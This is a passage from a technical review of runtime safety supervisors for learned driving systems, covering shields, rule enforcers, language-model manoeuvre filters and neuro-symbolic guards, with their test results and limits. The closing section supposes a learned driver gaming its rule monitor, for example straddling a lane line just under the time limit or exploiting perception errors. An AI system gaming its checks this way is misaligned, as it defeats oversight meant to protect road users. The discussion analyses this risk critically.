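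In ordinary simulated traffic, the car in front rarely brakes hard, so the new network had little chance to learn how to respond. The team tested it behind a car that made emergency stops, with the ego vehicle braking only at its weakest guaranteed rate. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With either the fallback or the shield, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47. The shield let the car keep its speed in 6.3% of steps, while the fallback never did. The reward does not show how much slower the supervised car drove.

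A verification tool can also check a network against the same formula before the network drives. For the first network, the tool took 3.6 hours and found about 14,900 regions of inputs with unsafe outputs. The team then trained a second network with more emergency braking. It completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, but the tool still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

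Some of the crashes were artefacts of the simulator. In 181 of the ordinary-traffic cases and 40 of the others, the cars collided even when the ego vehicle braked fully, which the proof rules out. These collisions disappeared when the simulator's time steps were shorter. In nearly all of these cases, the network's own action still led to a crash.

### Correcting the supplied networks

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues kept the supplied networks and corrected their outputs. Their enforcer is an executable model written with Asmeta, a set of tools for state machines. Its main rule slows the car if the gap is no larger than the RSS distance. Other versions also speed the car up when the road ahead is clear or move it to the right lane when that lane is free.

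The case study supplied two kinds of network. One was trained to drive fast without collisions, and the other, called adversarial, was rewarded for colliding. Each run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds. With one decision per second, the results included these:

| Road and network | Enforcer | Crashes in 50 runs | Average distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one lane, ordinary | none | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
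| one lane, ordinary | worst-case distance | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| one lane, ordinary | RSS distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| one lane, ordinary | RSS distance, speeds up when clear | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| three lanes, ordinary | none | 4 | 1.97 km | – |
| three lanes, ordinary | as above, and keeps right | 0 | 2.01 km | 49% |
| three lanes, adversarial | none | 50 | 0.35 km | – |
| three lanes, adversarial | as above, and keeps right | 1 | 1.97 km | 50% |

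Across all configurations, there were 210 crashes in 400 unsupervised runs and one crash in 800 supervised runs. The network that had been trained to crash accounted for 200 of the 210. The ordinary network crashed 10 times without supervision, always on the three-lane road, so the benefit of supervising an ordinary network is real but much smaller than it appears from the totals.

The enforcer added at most about 6 seconds of computing time to a 100-second run with two decisions per second, or roughly 0.03 seconds per decision. Its effect on driving speed depended on the rule. Enforcing the RSS distance reduced how far the ordinary network drove on one lane by about 8%, while enforcing the worst-case distance reduced it by over 90%.

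Bombarda and colleagues also checked their model with a model checker, proving, for example, that the enforcer always orders the car to slow down when the gap is too small. This result is weaker than Prebet and colleagues' proof because it covers the command and not the resulting motion. The supplied networks use the same speed-target commands that Prebet and colleagues found unreliable, so an order to slow down might not always make the car brake.

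### Filtering a language model's decisions

The SanDRA software (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) supervises a language model that chooses driving manoeuvres. The model receives a text description of the scene and returns three pairs of actions, ranked from best to worst. One pair might be "accelerate" and "change to the right lane". SanDRA translates each pair into LTL and can add German traffic rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits.

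It then applies reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the car could reach at each moment while avoiding other vehicles and satisfying the formulas. If the set of states becomes empty before the end of the planning period, the software rejects the pair and tries the next. If all three fail, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre prepared in parallel, such as braking to a standstill.

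In one example, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user had asked it to "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate and move right. The reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead blocked every remaining position. Its second choice, to move right at the same speed, also failed. The third, to slow down in the same lane, passed the collision check but failed once the traffic rules were included, because the car was already too close to the vehicle ahead to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. With all three choices rejected, SanDRA used the fail-safe stop.

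The exact reachable set is generally too hard to compute, so the software uses a slightly larger one. If that set is empty, the manoeuvre is impossible, but a non-empty set does not guarantee a trajectory the car can drive. This is one reason the fail-safe manoeuvre has to be ready.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average, whereas GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer. A car at 50 km/h covers 77 metres in that time. A small Qwen3 model running locally took 0.67 seconds, during which the car would cover about 9 metres. In the driving tests with GPT-4o, the car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds of simulated time, so the simulator must have waited for the model.

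Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, another language-model driver, in highway-env. These are the results for 30 runs per method on a crowded four-lane highway:

| Method | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Steps obeying all rules, of 30 | Fail-safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | 8.0 | – |
| SanDRA, most likely behaviour of others | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 10.9 | 6.8% |
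| SanDRA, most likely behaviour, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 19.9 | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all assumed behaviours of others | 100% | 88.6 m | 14.1 | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all assumed behaviours, with traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 20.9 | 26.9% |

The distances include only completed runs. With all assumed behaviours and the traffic rules, SanDRA covered 26% less distance than DiLu. Part of this difference arose because most runs started with the cars too close together, so SanDRA had to brake first. DiLu also differs from SanDRA in its prompts and memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supervisor.

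### End-to-end drivers in 2026

An end-to-end driver is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a trajectory or control commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, reports that most of the public evidence for the safety of such systems comes from benchmark results. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need runtime mechanisms that monitor or constrain the network.

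*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) attaches a guard of this kind to TFv6, a leading end-to-end driver, without retraining it. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule limits throttle, braking or steering, and the guard replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one.

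For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

v = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

With 15 metres left and braking at 5 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can still stop in time is 12.2 m/s. A car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) is about 1.6 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a constant, say 5 m/s, and negates the result, which gives an upper limit of −0.33 on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). If the network outputs 0.4, the guard changes the command to −0.33, but it leaves a command of −0.5 unchanged because that already brakes harder. A third of full braking may be less than the 5 m/s² used in the calculation, so the guard also needs the safety buffer that it subtracts from the distance.

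The team tested the guard in the CARLA simulator on 100 pairs of routes. Each pair contained the same hazard, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones:

| Measure | Familiar, without / with guard | Unfamiliar, without / with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed successfully | 93.3% / 92.3% | 70.7% / 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 / 86.7 | 79.5 / 80.0 |

Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, collisions with static objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the share of routes with penalties for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard, not the team's own runs, so differences in the test set-up could explain some of the change.

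Other systems intervene earlier, by changing the plan. *DriveSafer* (2026) replaces an unsafe trajectory with a safe alternative or an early stop, and raised a planner's score on the NAVSIM benchmark by 2.2 points to 90.3. In *Commit2Drive* (2026), rules can replace a network's high-level decision, which another part of the network turns into a trajectory. In one test run, two rules set the decision in 28.1% of steps, and the trajectory followed it in 7,372 of 7,375 cases. The driving score fell slightly with the rules active, from 53.09 to 51.57, but the experiment was meant to test whether rules could take over, not the quality of these two rules.

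*Commit2Drive* also gives a reason to check the trajectory as well as the stated decision. In one simulated drive, a model called MindDrive detected a pedestrian, and its stated decision was to maintain speed. Its planned trajectory accelerated instead, and the car hit the pedestrian 0.8 seconds later. Checking only the stated decision would have missed the acceleration.

None of these results comes from a full-size car on the road. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) reports preliminary experiments with F1TENTH, a platform for small-scale racing cars, and calls for broader tests on real robots. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) tested a safety filter on a wheeled rover among pedestrians and on a quadrotor. *SENTIL* (2026) did run on a physical autonomous vehicle, where a Raspberry Pi 4 checked 60 specifications 85 times a second during a two-hour drive and missed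 no deadlines. This shows that a small computer can monitor a real drive, but not that rules can safely overrule an end-to-end driver in traffic.

### What the guarantee covers

A safety proof applies only to the encoded rule. Prebet and colleagues proved that two cars in one lane do not collide, but their proof does not cover speed limits, traffic lights or lane changes. An encoded rule can also cover only part of a duty. Bombarda and colleagues' enforcer treats the right lane as free if no vehicle would be visible ahead after the lane change. It does not check for a faster vehicle coming from behind, so it could order a dangerous lane change.

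The proof also depends on how other road users are assumed to behave. In the example with two cars at 72 km/h, the 25-metre gap would no longer be enough for the car behind to keep its speed if the car in front could brake at 8 m/s². Without traffic rules, SanDRA avoided every collision on the crowded highway only when it planned for all assumed behaviours of other vehicles.

Perception has to be correct too. The one crash with Bombarda and colleagues' enforcer happened because the simulator reported only the four closest vehicles ahead. The nearest vehicle in the ego vehicle's own lane was missing from the data until the ego vehicle overtook a car in another lane. The enforcer, which made one decision per second, then reacted too late. The team saw no crashes in 100 runs with two decisions per second, but acknowledge that rare failures may remain.

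Finally, a safe action must still exist. Prebet and colleagues exclude starting positions from which a crash is unavoidable, but another driver can create such a position by cutting in. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe a case where the network planned a route into the oncoming lane. No permitted command remained, so the guard stopped the car. This avoided a collision in the simulator, but a car stopped partway into an oncoming lane is still in danger. *Policy Library CBF* reduces this problem by simulating several fallback manoeuvres in parallel within milliseconds and looking for one that stays safe, but it cannot help if none of them does.

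### Shared perception

The most serious objection to these supervisors is that they often rely on the same perception as the driver they supervise, so both can miss the same pedestrian. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard, for example, takes its detections, scene map and planned path from the driving network. They acknowledge that its corrections are safe only if perception detects the hazard.

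They respond by adding raw radar data. Radar can detect a solid object even if the network doesn't recognise it, and in one test this stopped the car from driving into a painted wall that the network had taken for open road. The guard ignores radar signals away from the planned path so that the car doesn't brake for every parked vehicle. The fall in collisions with static objects fits this explanation, but the team did not report results with the radar turned off. Radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so the red-light rule still relies on the network and offers little protection when the network mistakes red for green.

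A separately trained monitor could catch some of these errors. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* estimates from images how close a rule is to being broken, and its calibrated error margins achieved the guaranteed coverage on real Waymo driving data. Such a monitor will not necessarily make the same mistakes as the learned driver, but glare or fog can still cause errors in both if they use the same camera.

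On balance, the objection holds for any rule that depends on something only the learned perception can recognise. It is much weaker for rules about distances to solid objects, because radar or a laser scanner measures those distances independently.

### Hazards caused by intervention

A supervisor that intervenes often can create new dangers. Sudden braking may surprise the driver behind, and the corrections can put a learned driver in situations it rarely met in training. For example, under the worst-case rule in Bombarda and colleagues' tests, the enforcer slowed the car until no vehicle was visible ahead, then stopped intervening. The empty road led the ordinary network to slow the car further until it stopped. These runs appear in the table as crash-free, but a car that stops on a motorway for no reason is a serious hazard.

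On the crowded highway, the version of SanDRA that allowed for all assumed behaviours but left out the traffic rules complied with the rule against unnecessary braking in only 14.3 of 30 steps. Adding the rules raised this to 23.9. However, Lin and colleagues define braking as justified whenever the car takes a fail-safe action. If the counts use this definition, the supervisor's own emergency stops could never count as unnecessary.

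One reply is that interventions can be gentler. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues choose the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed, and Bombarda and colleagues added a rule for speeding up that kept the car from coming to a stop. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* makes the filter stricter when the network is less confident. In preliminary tests, this filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed setting in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions. This works only if the network is less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

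Another reply is that the supervised cars crashed less overall, even counting any collisions the interventions caused. This is good evidence for simulated traffic, but simulated drivers may respond to sudden braking more reliably than people do. A convincing test would include following drivers who are sometimes distracted, and would count rear-end collisions and near misses separately.

### Training against the monitor

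Engineers can also use the verdicts during training, so that the driver needs fewer corrections later. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) rewards a driving model for actions that satisfy encoded rules. The share of rule checks the model passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, and the evaluated samples contained no violations of the rule on priority for other road users.

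A learned driver can learn to satisfy the formula without obeying the rule. For example, a driver trained to avoid violation verdicts from Yu and colleagues' lane-line monitor could learn to repeatedly straddle the line for just under the 6-second limit. It could also learn to exploit errors in the predicates, for instance by driving where the perception model tends to misjudge the car's position.

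The reward in the 2026 study also penalises actions that differ from those of an expert driver. This should discourage strange behaviour such as straddling the line, unless the expert does it too. The higher pass rate alone doesn't show that the learned driver avoids such behaviour, because a driver that exploited a gap in the encoded rules would also pass more checks.

Prebet and colleagues' second network passed all 1,000 tests after training on harder traffic, yet an exhaustive search found thousands of situations in which it crashed. They did not train it against their monitor, but random tests can also miss gaps in a rule's formula that a driver has learned to exploit. Engineers could score the trained driver on a second encoding of each rule, not used in the reward, and have people review a sample of the drives that passed. They should also keep the shield active after training, although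 a shield built from the same formula would have the same gaps.
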